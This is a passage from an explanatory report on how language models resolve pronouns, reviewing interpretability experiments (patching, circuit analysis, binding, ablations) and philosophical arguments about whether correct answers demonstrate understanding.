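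Next they tried to change the model's answer by taking a vector that encoded only the candidate it had not chosen and adding it to the model's vectors at regular intervals during the reasoning. The log-odds of the final answer moved in the intended direction in 67 to 83% of cases, against 50% expected by chance. As with the weak score, a case could count as a success even if the answer stayed the same.

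This shows that what the models encode about the candidates while they reason affects their answers, but not how they come to favour the flower. Adding a vector that encodes "flower" could make the word "flower" more likely whatever the sentence was about. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know which components lead a model to settle on one option. An equivalent of the ALBERT experiment would swap vectors between two versions of the sentence, one in which the flower had pollen and one in which, say, the bee was looking for pollen.

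### Path patching and plural pronouns

Activation patching measures a component's total effect, including its effect through later components. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced path patching to isolate the direct effect. The researcher swaps a head's output as before, but holds later heads at their original values so that the change can't reach the answer through them. Suppose swapping a head lowers the log-odds of the right answer from 2 to −1, a total effect of 3. If the log-odds fall only to 1.5 with the later heads held fixed, the direct effect is 0.5, and most of the head's influence passes through other heads. Researchers can map a circuit by repeating this for one connection after another, working backwards from the answer.

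Dang and colleagues used both kinds of patching to study how Qwen3-1.7B, a small left-to-right model, chooses between "her" and "them". They paired "When John saw Mary and her sister, he waved at" with the same text using "bike" in place of "sister". They generated 300 sentence beginnings of each kind and, for the patching, kept only those in which the model predicted a plural pronoun after "sister". They swapped in vectors from the "bike" version and measured the relative change in the probability of the plural pronoun, so a fall from 0.40 to 0.30 counts as −25%.

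They identified three groups of heads:

- Pronoun selection heads (heads 12 and 13 in layer 23) have the most direct influence on the choice. From the last word, "at", they attend to both Mary and the sister if the model is going to predict "them", and mostly to Mary in the "bike" version.
- Plurality formation heads, of which head 9 in layer 17 is the strongest, supply information to the selection heads. From "at", this head attends to the whole phrase "Mary and her sister", but in the other version it stops before "bike".
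- A pronoun interpretation head (head 6 in layer 13) attends from "he" to John and from "her" to Mary. When the researchers added "them" to the text, it attended from there to the whole phrase "Mary and her sister".

Only the attention heads in layer 23 directly affected the answer. Within that layer's selection heads, swapping the query at "at" made no difference, but swapping the key and value at "sister" greatly reduced the probability of the plural pronoun. The selection heads thus depend on what the model has stored at "sister". The role of the heads in layer 17 is less clear. The patching suggests that they affect what the selection heads read at "sister", but their reported attention pattern starts from "at". In a left-to-right model, information can't flow from "at" back to an earlier word, so this pattern can't explain the effect at "sister".

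The interpretation head is the part of the circuit most relevant to whom a pronoun refers to. It affected the result by about 25%, so it plays a causal role. But the evidence that it links "them" to the two women is an attention pattern, and John and Mary usually differ in gender, which makes "he" and "her" easy to resolve.

### Similar people and the word "and"

People are more willing to use "them" for two entities of the same kind than for two of different kinds, and for two joined by "and" than for two joined by "with". Dang and colleagues tested whether models share these preferences, using about 350 sentence beginnings. The estimates below are sums of coefficients from their regression, for pairs of people of different genders. Each figure is the probability of the plural pronoun minus that of the singular one, so a positive number means "them" is more likely.

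| Mary and the other entity | Linked by "and" | Linked by "with" |
|---|---|---|
| David | 0.33 | −0.34 |
| her brother | 0.13 | −0.46 |
| her bike | −0.53 | −0.63 |

Both effects go in the same direction as in people. "With" makes less difference for the bike, probably because "them" is already unlikely there. The researchers used earlier psychological studies for the comparison and didn't give people the same sentences, so they could compare only the direction of the effects, not their size.

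Replacing "sister" with "bike" probably doesn't isolate the grouping of two people, because it also replaces a living thing with an object. The researchers chose verbs such as "waved at" and "laughed at" because they don't suit objects. A model could therefore avoid "them" simply because people don't wave at bikes, without determining whether Mary and the bike form a group. The patching result fits this simpler explanation, since the most important information was at the word that changed from a person to an object.

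Replacing "and" with "with" is a better test, because both people stay in the sentence and John can wave at either. The table shows a large drop for these sentences too, from 0.13 to −0.46 for Mary and her brother. The strongest plurality formation head also paid almost no attention to the second person after "with". Dang and colleagues used this change in some of their patching and found that swaps at the linking word had a considerable effect. So the circuit probably responds to grouping and not only to whether something is alive. But the model could have learned a surface cue, that "them" often follows "and".

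A further control could use "Mary without her sister", which has the same number of words as "Mary and her sister" and mentions the same two people, but means that John saw only one of them. To test the role of living things separately, researchers could use two objects and a verb that suits them, as in "When John found the lamp and the bike, he repaired". If the same heads also lead the model to "them" in this sentence, those heads can't just be detecting people.

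The attention patterns looked much the same with another sentence template, in a smaller Qwen3 model and in GPT-2 Medium. Dang and colleagues say they don't know whether the circuit serves only coreference.

### Choosing between two names in GPT-2

The best-known circuit of this kind doesn't involve pronouns. Wang and colleagues studied how the smallest GPT-2 completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is Mary, the indirect object of "gave". Across 100,000 such sentences, the model assigned the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The average logit difference, which is the natural logarithm of the odds between the two names, was 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1.

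The researchers started from the output and used path patching to work backwards. A few heads in the last layers, which they called name movers, attend from the final word to Mary and copy her name into the answer. These heads could copy John's name just as well. They prefer Mary because four earlier heads change their queries in a way that steers them away from John. Those four heads in turn rely on heads that work at the second "John", detect that the name has occurred before, and pass on where. The position of the first "John" matters more for this than the name itself. In all, the circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads, and it roughly carries out a three-step rule:

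1. Find all the names in the text.
2. Discard any name that appears twice.
3. Output the name that is left.

GPT-2 chooses Mary by detecting a repeated word, which is a shortcut because this rule uses no information about giving or drinks. A reader with a situation model would reach the same answer because John is handing over the drink.

The rule should fail when both names appear twice, so Wang and colleagues added a sentence about Mary having a good day. The model then ranked the wrong name higher 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence was about John instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the added length didn't cause the errors. The researchers had used interventions to find a shortcut inside the model, and the shortcut let them predict which sentences would mislead it.

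However, the model still got about three quarters of these sentences right, although the rule leaves it with no name to output. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested similar sentences, in which "Mary was happy" came before the last clause. GPT-2's average logit difference fell from 3.48 to 2.12, which still gives Mary a probability of about 89% if the choice is between the two names. With a third mention of Mary, the difference fell to 1.23. The researchers searched for circuits that handle these sentences and found all the same heads, with some added connections from the extra names. The circuit is therefore more flexible than the three-step rule suggests.

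They also found a problem with testing a circuit in isolation. Researchers usually do this by ablation, switching off everything outside the circuit, often by replacing its output with an average over many sentences. On the original sentences, Wang and colleagues' circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference. On the sentences with extra mentions of Mary, the isolated circuit did better than the whole model, with logit differences of 2.72 and 3.17. It scored this high because the ablation had cut off the signals from the repeated "Mary" and left only those from the repeated "John", which pointed the circuit to the right answer every time.

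Ablation can also understate a component's importance. When Wang and colleagues switched off all the name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. The researchers suspect that this backup comes from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. They also searched for combinations of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently. The largest gap was 87% of the original logit difference, so their account of the circuit is incomplete.

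GPT-2 may also use different heads depending on how a sentence conveys gender. In a student project posted on an online forum in 2026, switching off five heads reversed the model's small average preference for the right pronoun after prompts like "Alice gave Bob the book because", but not when the text stated a person's gender, as in "Alex, who is female". This evidence is weak because the project used only 20 prompts per condition.

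### A version with two heads

A model can solve the two-name task with far fewer components. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (Adhikari, 2026) reduces the task to sequences of symbols, such as John, Mary, John and a marker, after which the model has to produce the name that occurred once. A transformer with one layer and two attention heads, trained only on this reduced task, got every sequence right.

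One of the two heads adds both names to the output, and the other adds the right name and subtracts the wrong one. If each contribution has a size of 1, Mary gets 1 + 1 = 2 and John gets 1 − 1 = 0. A model with a single head gave each name a probability of about one half, because it could copy the names but couldn't also select which one to drop. Without information about word positions, the two-head model's accuracy fell to about 70%.

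GPT-2 uses 26 heads where two can be enough, so the size of a circuit is weak evidence of how much a model understands. Adhikari suggests that large models have more complicated circuits because they have to handle many tasks at once. GPT-2's version of the task is also harder, since it has to find the names among other words and in sentences with different structures.

The small model had only six names to learn, which allow 60 different sequences, and every round of training included all of them. Its perfect score therefore can't show whether it would get the right answer for two names it had never seen together.

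## Intervention experiments on keeping track of each person's pronoun

A text that mentions several people may use a different pronoun for each, and a model has to track which pronoun goes with which person. Here is an example: "The technician thought they were having a bad day. The customer felt energetic because she had slept well. The technician said that ___ had completed the repair." The right word is "they", because the first sentence uses it for the technician. The most recent pronoun is "she", and many models would choose "he" if given only the last sentence. A model's answer therefore suggests whether it linked the pronoun to the technician, repeated the last pronoun, or relied on a stereotype.

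### How often models choose the right pronoun

*Robust Pronoun Fidelity with English LLMs* (Gautam, Bingert and colleagues, 2024) calls this task pronoun fidelity and introduces RUFF, a dataset of over five million such texts, to measure it. The texts cover 60 occupations and four pronouns: "he", "she", "they" and the newer "xe". Up to five sentences about the other person come between the introduction and the blank. Two people each filled in 600 of the blanks and got 99.8% right.

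The researchers tested 37 versions of older models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. For most models, they compared how probable the text was with each of the four pronouns, so guessing would score 25%. When the text mentioned nobody else, every model beat guessing, and MosaicBERT, a variant of BERT, scored 95%. Adding one sentence about another person lowered accuracy by 34 percentage points on average. With five such sentences, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored only 37%, while MosaicBERT still scored 87%.

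Left-to-right models got steadily worse as the number of extra sentences grew, and a growing share of their errors repeated the other person's pronoun. Models that read the words on both sides did worst with one extra sentence, then partly recovered as more were added. Gautam and colleagues suggest that training to predict the next word may make left-to-right models favour recent words.

The right pronoun always comes first in these texts, so a model could get every item right by repeating the first pronoun, without linking it to a person. This shortcut makes MosaicBERT's 87% less impressive. Gautam and colleagues acknowledge the problem and warn others not to train models on the data.

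*GRUFF* (2026) adapts the task to German, where the article, noun and pronoun must agree in grammatical gender. After "der Tierarzt" (the vet, masculine), a model could often choose "er" from the noun's gender without recalling the first sentence. The English word "technician" has no grammatical gender, so English is a cleaner test of recall in this respect.

### Models trained to reason in steps

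Asking an older model to think step by step made its pronoun choices worse, but training on step-by-step reasoning seems to help. *Training in Step-by-Step Formal Reasoning Improves Pronominal Reasoning in Language Models* (Gautam, 2026) compared six open models with versions that DeepSeek had trained further on 800,000 examples, three quarters of them worked solutions in mathematics, code and logic. Accuracy rose on all six datasets, three on pronoun interpretation and three on pronoun fidelity. The average relative gain was 31%, which would take a model from 40% to about 52%.

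Part of the gain came from following instructions better. Five of the six original models had received no instruction tuning, and some of their answers were incomplete or weren't pronouns. The sixth, a 70-billion-parameter Llama, was already instruction-tuned, and it did worse on RUFF texts about one person after the reasoning training. Gautam also looked at versions of the four Qwen models with ordinary instruction tuning. Instruction tuning helped more than the reasoning training on pronoun fidelity, but the reasoning training helped more on pronoun interpretation. So there is better evidence that learning to reason helps models work out whom a pronoun refers to than that it helps them reuse the right pronoun.

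Most of the retrained models still did only slightly better than chance. But they are small open models from 2025, so the result is little evidence about the leading systems of late 2026.

### How models bind people to their properties

To use "they" for the technician, a model has to bind the pronoun to the technician. Binding means internally linking an entity to its own properties. Feng and Steinhardt (2023) studied this in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, using texts in which, for example, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. The model then had to name the city where one of them lives.

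They proposed that the model adds the same tag to the vectors of things that belong together. Alice and France would share one tag, and Bob and Thailand another. To answer a question about Bob, the model would look for the country with Bob's tag. In the technician text, "technician" and "they" would share a tag, and so would "customer" and "she".

If the tags are vectors, researchers can swap them by addition and subtraction. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the two tags by averaging over many texts. They added it to the vector at France and subtracted it from the vector at Thailand, which should make the model place Alice in Bangkok. In a 30-billion-parameter Llama, accuracy on the two questions fell from 99 and 100% to 0 and 3%. When they also swapped the two people's tags, so that the right pairs matched again, accuracy returned to 97 and 99%. Changing the vectors by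 random amounts had almost no effect. This is strong evidence that the model stores and uses something like a tag, at least in simple texts like these.

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, traced a similar process through attention heads. Their texts placed objects in seven labelled boxes, such as an apple in box F, and ended with "Box F contains the". They found a circuit of 72 heads in Llama-7B. Heads at the earlier mention of box F collect information about that part of the text, other heads carry it to the end, and a last group uses it to attend to "apple". The circuit alone got 66% of the items right, the same as the whole model, while guessing would get 14%. It mainly passes along the box's place in the list, rather than the name of the box or the object.

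This seems to conflict with Feng and Steinhardt's finding that swapping the positions of two people's vectors hardly changed the answers, but both findings could be right. Feng and Steinhardt moved the vectors after the model had processed the text. If the tag records that Alice belongs to the first pair, moving her vector later wouldn't change the tag.

A mechanism based only on position works for short lists but becomes unreliable for longer ones. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) used lists of up to 20 pairs, such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", followed by a question like "Who loves pie?" A model that relies on position first locates pie in the second pair, then retrieves the person from that pair. The position signal is sharp at the start and end of a list, but in the middle it spreads over neighbouring pairs.

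As an invented example, if the signal follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3 pairs, its strength one pair away from the correct pair is only 0.4% of its peak. With a standard deviation of 2 pairs, it is 88%, so the signal barely distinguishes the two pairs. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues swapped in a vector that pointed to the middle of a 20-pair list, position alone accounted for only about 20% of the answers. Many of the other answers came from pairs near the one the vector pointed to.

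Two other mechanisms make up for this. In the lexical mechanism, the model uses the word "pie" in the question to find what is bound to it. In the reflexive mechanism, it uses a pointer that leads directly to the answer, "Ann". The model needs the reflexive mechanism here because it reads left to right, so it can't add information about "pie" to the earlier vector at "Ann". The technician text has only two people, and the technician comes first, so the model could do well there using position alone.

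### Searching for three mechanisms

Trinley and colleagues tested whether binding, recency and stereotypes each affect a model's choice of pronoun. They used distributed alignment search, a refinement of activation patching. Ordinary patching replaces a whole vector, which may carry several kinds of information at once. Distributed alignment search tries to replace only the part that encodes one of them:

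1. Run the model on two texts, the base and the source, and save a vector from the same layer in each run.
2. Rotate both vectors, which describes the same information along new axes.
3. Replace some of the base vector's rotated numbers with those from the source.
4. Rotate the result back and let the model finish its answer to the base text.
5. Adjust the rotation, and how many numbers to replace, until the answers match the mechanism's predictions as often as possible.

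Suppose a vector has only two numbers, whose difference encodes the pronoun and whose sum encodes everything else. The base vector is (5, 3), with a difference of 2, and the source vector is (4, 6), with a difference of −2. Combining the base's sum of 8 with the source's difference gives (3, 5). Replacing either number in the base with the matching number from the source would have changed the sum as well.

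The researchers built three sets of 14,400 text pairs. In each set, two mechanisms predict the same pronoun for the source text and the third predicts a different one. The table shows the predictions for their examples.

| Set | Binding | Recency | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolates binding | she | he | he |
| Isolates recency | he | she | he |
| Isolates stereotype | she | she | he |

The next table gives each mechanism's interchange accuracy, the share of swaps after which the model chose the pronoun the mechanism predicts. Each figure comes from the set that isolates that mechanism. Choosing at random among "he", "she" and "they" would give about 0.33.

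| Model | Binding | Recency | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.38 |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| OLMo 2, 13 billion | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.95 |

Most of these figures are well above chance, and no mechanism scores highest in every model. When the researchers also tested each rotation on the other sets, recency behaved differently from binding and stereotype. In Gemma, for example, the recency rotation scored 0.99 on the set that isolates recency but 0.12 and 0.00 on the others. The binding and stereotype rotations tended to do well or badly on the same sets, perhaps because both mechanisms link a pronoun to an occupation.

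However, a high score shows only that a swap can produce a certain answer. On the set that isolates binding, one rotation made Qwen choose the binding answer in 93% of cases. Other rotations, trained on the same pairs of texts, made it choose the recency answer in 95% of cases or the stereotype answer in 100%. The search could push Qwen towards either of two pronouns, so its success doesn't show which one Qwen would normally choose, or why.

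In all three sets, the source text in the printed example mentions only the technician, so the technician's pronoun is also the most recent one. Yet in two of the sets, the predictions for binding and recency differ. Either the examples leave out a sentence about the customer, or the recency prediction comes from the base text. If the source texts contain only one pronoun, it is unclear how well the sets separate the two mechanisms.

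The evidence on where the mechanisms are located is also shaky. For the 7-billion-parameter OLMo, the paper's text places binding, recency and stereotype at layers 8, 6 and 0, while a table gives 14, 16 and 14. In Llama, the best layer was 8 for all three.

### Combining the three mechanisms

Trinley and colleagues then combined the mechanisms in one formula:

score(a) = *w*(binding) if a is the bound pronoun + *w*(recency) if a is the most recent pronoun + *w*(stereotype) if a is the stereotypical pronoun

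Here, a is "he", "she" or "they", and each *w* is a weight fitted to the model's behaviour. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose the weights are 1 for binding, 1.5 for recency and 0.5 for stereotype. In the technician text, "they" scores 1, "she" (the customer's pronoun) scores 1.5 and "he" scores 0.5, which gives probabilities of about 0.31, 0.51 and 0.19.

The claim that the mixture accounts for 91 to 99.5% of the models' predictions is easy to misread as the share of answers it gets right. The figure actually measures how similar the formula's probabilities are to the model's. It is called Jensen–Shannon similarity and equals 1 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and 0 when they don't overlap:

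similarity = 1 − [H(average of the two) − average of their H values]

H is entropy, which measures how evenly the probabilities are spread. It is calculated by multiplying each probability by minus its base-2 logarithm and adding up the results.

Suppose a model gives the three pronouns probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the formula gives each a third. The entropies are 1.295 and 1.585 bits, which average 1.440. Averaging the two sets of probabilities gives 0.467, 0.317 and 0.217, with an entropy of 1.517 bits. The similarity is 1 − (1.517 − 1.440), or 0.92, even though the formula uses no information about the pronouns. With three options, equal probabilities always score at least 0.54.

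Gur-Arieh and colleagues used the same measure and reported this baseline. With 20 options, giving each option equal probability scored about 0.5, their mixture scored 0.95, and a purely positional model scored only 0.44. Trinley and colleagues report no such baseline, so their headline figures are hard to judge. The drop in similarity when they remove parts of the formula is more informative.

| Model | Full formula | Without binding | Without recency | Without stereotype | Binding only |
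|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.970 | 0.974 | 0.972 | 0.967 | 0.949 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 0.943 | 0.934 | 0.920 | 0.936 | 0.889 |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion | 0.995 | 0.994 | 0.991 | 0.983 | 0.908 |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 0.961 | 0.961 | 0.943 | 0.945 | 0.884 |
| OLMo 2, 13 billion | 0.953 | 0.975 | 0.928 | 0.931 | 0.959 |
| OLMo 2, 32 billion | 0.991 | 0.987 | 0.988 | 0.987 | 0.980 |
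| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 0.958 | 0.957 | 0.947 | 0.935 | 0.874 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 0.976 | 0.952 | 0.962 | 0.954 | 0.898 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.915 | 0.915 | 0.871 | 0.859 | 0.700 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 0.964 | 0.962 | 0.947 | 0.936 | 0.864 |

Binding alone reaches a score of 0.70 to 0.98. Removing binding from the full formula usually makes little difference, while removing both recency and stereotype lowers the score in nine of the ten models. Trinley and colleagues conclude that the models rely mainly on recency and stereotype, and that binding adds little and sometimes only noise.

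For the 13-billion-parameter OLMo, similarity rises by 0.022 when binding is removed, and binding alone also does better than the full formula. A well-fitted full formula should do at least as well as either on the data used to fit it, because fitting can set any unhelpful weight to zero. So either the fitting was imperfect or the researchers tested the formula on different data. If either can produce a difference of 0.022, most of the changes from removing one mechanism are too small to interpret.

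### Why binding may seem to add so little

The models' ordinary answers suggest that binding, or something that looks like it, matters more than the formula implies. When a sentence about the customer comes second, choosing the most recent pronoun is always wrong. Following a stereotype is right about a third of the time, because the texts use each pronoun about equally often for the technician. So a model that used only these two mechanisms could get at most about 33% right. All ten models did better, from 43% for the smallest OLMo to 82% for the largest Qwen, with the 9-billion-parameter Gemma at 80%.

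One reason for the mismatch may be that the researchers fitted the formula to the probabilities the models gave after a vector from the source text had replaced one from the base text, not to these ordinary answers. The source texts are also designed so that two mechanisms make the same prediction. If binding and recency both predict "she", the formula can predict it without binding by giving recency more weight.

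The formula also gives binding a single weight but gives recency and stereotype three each, one for each pronoun. If a model rarely produces "they" for anyone, only the recency and stereotype weights can reflect this. Some of the apparent effect of recency and stereotype may therefore be a general preference for certain pronouns.

So a model could bind pronouns to people and use the result, even though a separate term for this binding adds little to the formula. Alternatively, binding may play a small role and the models may often repeat the first pronoun, since the technician always comes first in the RUFF texts.

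A text about three people could separate these explanations. If the technician came second, the right pronoun would be neither the first nor the most recent. This would also be a harder test of binding, because the position signal is weakest in the middle of a list.

### Removing the heads that copy pronouns

Trinley and colleagues also looked for the attention heads involved. Based on earlier work on how models copy text, they expected two kinds. Concept-level heads would retrieve the technician and "their" pronoun as a unit, which both binding and stereotypes would require. Token-level heads would just repeat the last pronoun. They identified candidates by patching single heads between texts that mentioned the two people in opposite orders. They then switched off the highest-scoring heads one after another and tested each model on 50 new texts.

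| Model | Concept-level heads removed | Accuracy before and after | Token-level heads removed | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 11 | 1.00, 0.96 | 21 | 0.48, 0.76 |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion | 11 | 0.94, 0.16 | 72 | 0.80, 0.44 |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 11 | 0.80, 0.16 | 41 | 0.34, 0.08 |
| OLMo 2, 13 billion | 16 | 0.98, 0.70 | 61 | 0.68, 0.64 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 23 | 0.98, 0.86 | 49 | 0.80, 0.64 |
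| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 29 | 0.88, 0.30 | 1 | 0.46, 0.90 |

In three of the models, removing a few concept-level heads ruined performance, while removing the same number of random heads had little effect. Removing concept-level heads hardly affected Llama. Removing token-level heads improved Llama and Qwen, which the researchers take as evidence that the two kinds of copying compete. The paper lists Llama's gain as 0.40, but the accuracies it reports differ by only 0.28.

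The researchers also conclude that token-level copying is spread over many heads. Qwen is an exception, since removing one head nearly doubled its accuracy. In the smallest OLMo, removing 72 random heads lowered accuracy by 0.22, so a large part of the 0.36 drop may have had nothing to do with copying pronouns.

The gains make sense only if the last pronoun in the test texts was the wrong one. But in the paper's example text for removing token-level heads, the technician comes second, so the last pronoun is the right one. The two versions of the example may have been swapped in print. Llama's starting accuracy of 48% supports this, because it is close to the 51% it got on ordinary texts in which the customer came second.

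If the versions for the concept-level test were also swapped, the technician's pronoun was the most recent one in that test, so the supposed concept-level heads might also be copying the last pronoun. The improvement in Llama and Qwen is good reason to think some heads interfere with the right answer, but the division into two kinds of copying needs a clearer test.

### Stereotypes and default pronouns

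Trinley and colleagues tested each model for stereotypes by giving it the last sentence without context and recording which pronoun it preferred for each occupation. Some models' preferences look more like a default pronoun than a set of stereotypes. The smallest OLMo preferred "he" for all 60 occupations, including nurses. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo preferred "she" for 55, including engineers and surgeons, and the largest Llama preferred "they" for most.

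A model's default pronoun can also change with the context. Without context, the 8-billion-parameter Llama preferred "he" for more than half of the occupations. In texts that also mentioned a customer, it was right 97% of the time when the technician's pronoun was "they" but only 33% of the time when it was "he", so it seems to have leaned towards "they". A formula based on the assumption that this model defaults to "he" would wrongly describe how it makes many of its mistakes.

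Other researchers have tried to find the parts of a model that produce gender stereotypes. Trinley and colleagues describe a 2020 study in which Vig and others used interventions to isolate small sets of neurons and attention heads responsible for gender bias. In 2023, Chintam and others did similar work on GPT-2. Bashir and others searched for whole circuits in 2025, but the circuits they found were highly unstable. A large model may be able to do the same task through several circuits, in which case finding one wouldn't show that the model depends on it.

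## What answers and mechanisms can show about a world model

A situation model and a shortcut can both lead to the right antecedent. How much a right answer shows therefore depends on how likely each of them was to produce it. Statisticians express this as a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(right answer | situation model) ÷ P(right answer | shortcut)

The new odds that the system uses a situation model are the old odds multiplied by this ratio. If the ratio is 1, the answer is not evidence either way.

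The table uses invented figures for the two racecar sentences from the start of the report. The shortcut links speed with racecars, and the two explanations start out equally likely. The system with a situation model does a little worse on the misleading sentence because this association can distract it, as it can distract people.

| | The racecar zoomed by the school bus | The school bus zoomed by the racecar |
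|---|---|---|
| Chance of a right answer with a situation model | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Chance of a right answer with the shortcut | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Likelihood ratio for a right answer | 1.06 | 4.25 |
| Probability of a situation model after a right answer | 51% | 81% |
| Probability of a situation model after a wrong answer | 33% | 16% |

On these figures, one right answer to a misleading item provides as much evidence as 27 right answers to ordinary items.

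Adding up evidence like this assumes that the items are independent, and items from one template usually aren't. Suppose a fifth of the systems that use shortcuts have learned that whatever "zoomed by" is the fast one, and the rest always pick the racecar. A system that uses shortcuts still has a 0.2 chance of getting one misleading item right, but it has the same chance of getting ten in a row right. A system that uses a situation model but makes random errors on 15% of items also has about a 0.2 chance of getting ten in a row right (0.85 to the power of 10). A perfect score would then barely change the odds. Ten items with ten different verbs would be far more informative.

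In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much right answers can mislead in a different kind of task. They asked models whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, but a model that defaults to driving on all such questions would also get it right. They therefore wrote 100 pairs of everyday problems in which a small edit removes the hidden requirement, such as changing the object someone has to move from a couch to a lamp.

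Claude Opus 4.6 chose the action that met the requirement in nearly every trial where the requirement applied, which put it first among ten models. It also chose that action in 18% of the trials where the requirement didn't apply, and it fell to fourth when the researchers scored both halves of each pair. GPT-5.4 chose the action in 92% and 31% of these trials, respectively, and people chose it in 96% and 10%. The human figures slightly overstate people's accuracy, because the researchers used the same ratings to select the problems.

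They also varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres in seven open models. Distance shouldn't matter to a model that fully took in the requirement to bring the car. In all seven, the preference for walking fell with distance much as it did for a trip to a coffee shop, and the requirement only lowered it by a roughly constant amount. One model always favoured driving to the car wash, but only because its preference for walking was weak to begin with. These models take account of the requirement but don't treat it as decisive. The trophy and suitcase example similarly combined a standing preference with a shift caused by the context word.

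Even a good result on misleading pronouns would mostly be evidence of a situation model. A system uses a world model across many tasks, so evidence of a world model has to come from many tasks too.

### Whether reliable success is enough

Some philosophers think understanding consists of reliable, flexible success, which is also roughly how we judge whether other people understand. Michael Dummett argued in the 1970s that if a robot behaved in all the ways essential to a speaker of a language, we could say it knows what the words mean, however different its insides were. On this view, if a model could answer any sensible question about Paul and George, in any wording, it would make no sense to ask whether it *really* understood the sentence.

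A test covers only some sentences, while the claim is about all of them. Shieber (2006), in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, offers a statistical answer to this problem. Suppose we count a system as capable if it responds sensibly to at least half of all possible conversations, and we pass it if it does so for three quarters of a random sample of 1,000. An incapable system would then pass less than once in 10²⁷ attempts.

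Shieber's calculation works only if the sample is random. Writers of Winograd schemas pick their sentences by hand and throw out many of them, so the calculation doesn't justify generalizing from a high score to English as a whole. Models also scored lower on paraphrased schemas, which is a reason not to generalize informally either, although the models tested are now old. If understanding means flexible success, showing it takes much more than a high score on WinoGrande.

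### Whether the inner process matters

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued that no amount of good behaviour is enough for intelligence. He imagined programmers who write down every sensible conversation that could fit into an hour. When a questioner types something, their machine finds a stored conversation that begins that way and types the next line. It would converse as well as a person, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because the programmers worked out every reply in advance. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other.

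*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, contends that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. A more common objection is that nobody could build the machine. Hector Levesque, who proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge, used arithmetic to make this objection in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009). He imagines a person who can't add but has a book listing the sum of every possible set of twenty ten-digit numbers. The person would give perfect answers without adding, but the book would need 10²⁰⁰ entries, and Levesque puts the number of atoms in the universe at about 10¹⁰⁰. A pamphlet with a table of single-digit sums and instructions for carrying would be enough to produce the same answers, and Levesque argues that anyone who memorised it would have learned to add.

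Shieber applied the same reasoning to conversation. He estimated that the universe can hold about 10¹²⁰ bits, rounded this up to 10²⁰⁰ to be safe, and calculated that less than a minute of talk would expose a machine of that size that relied on memorised replies. Block had already replied that his machine only has to be logically possible. That is a fair defence of a claim about what "intelligence" means, but it matters much less for understanding how an actual transformer works.

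Pronoun tests, however, can be short enough for a model to store every answer. Suppose every test sentence follows the pattern of the Paul and George pair, with 1,000 possible verbs and 1,000 possible endings. A table of the right antecedents would have a million one-bit entries and take up 125 kilobytes, which would easily fit inside any language model. With five slots of 1,000 options each, the table would take up 125 terabytes, nearly 900 times the size of a model with 70 billion parameters stored at two bytes each. Size alone therefore can't rule out memorised answers on a narrow template, but it does for longer and more varied stories.

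A model could also use something between a table and an understanding of phone calls. In another paper, *On Our Best Behaviour*, Levesque discussed the question "Could a crocodile run a steeplechase?" A program might answer no just because it finds no mention of crocodiles in steeplechases. That answer is right, but the same method would give the wrong answer for gazelles. Levesque worried about shortcuts like this, which need little storage and work on a good share of questions, so he wanted tests on which they would fail.

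Block also says it would be crude chauvinism to deny that Martians were intelligent because they processed information differently from us. He suggests that his machine lacks a certain richness of processing, perhaps involving general principles of learning and problem solving, though he admits he can't say much more about it. So a transformer doesn't fail to understand a sentence merely because it uses attention heads where people use neurons. The relevant question is whether its process is more like looking up answers in the book of sums or working them out by the method in the pamphlet.

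### Cues that people share with models

One could object that using shortcuts doesn't rule out understanding. People tend to take a pronoun as referring to the subject, read more slowly when a reason doesn't fit the verb, and sometimes leave a pronoun unresolved. If this behaviour doesn't show that people lack understanding, it can't show that models lack it. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "anthropofabulation" for judging other creatures and machines against an exaggerated view of human ability. Much criticism of language models has this fault, including any that treats a preference for subjects as a sign of stupidity.

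Two systems can rely on the same cue but differ in what they can do when it fails. Readers in Stewart and colleagues' study often didn't work out who was leaving for the holidays, but they took the time to decide when they knew a question was coming. A reader who takes "it" to be the racecar can go back, notice that the bus did the overtaking, and change the answer. People use the cue to make a quick first guess that they can check more slowly, while a model might only be able to make the first guess.

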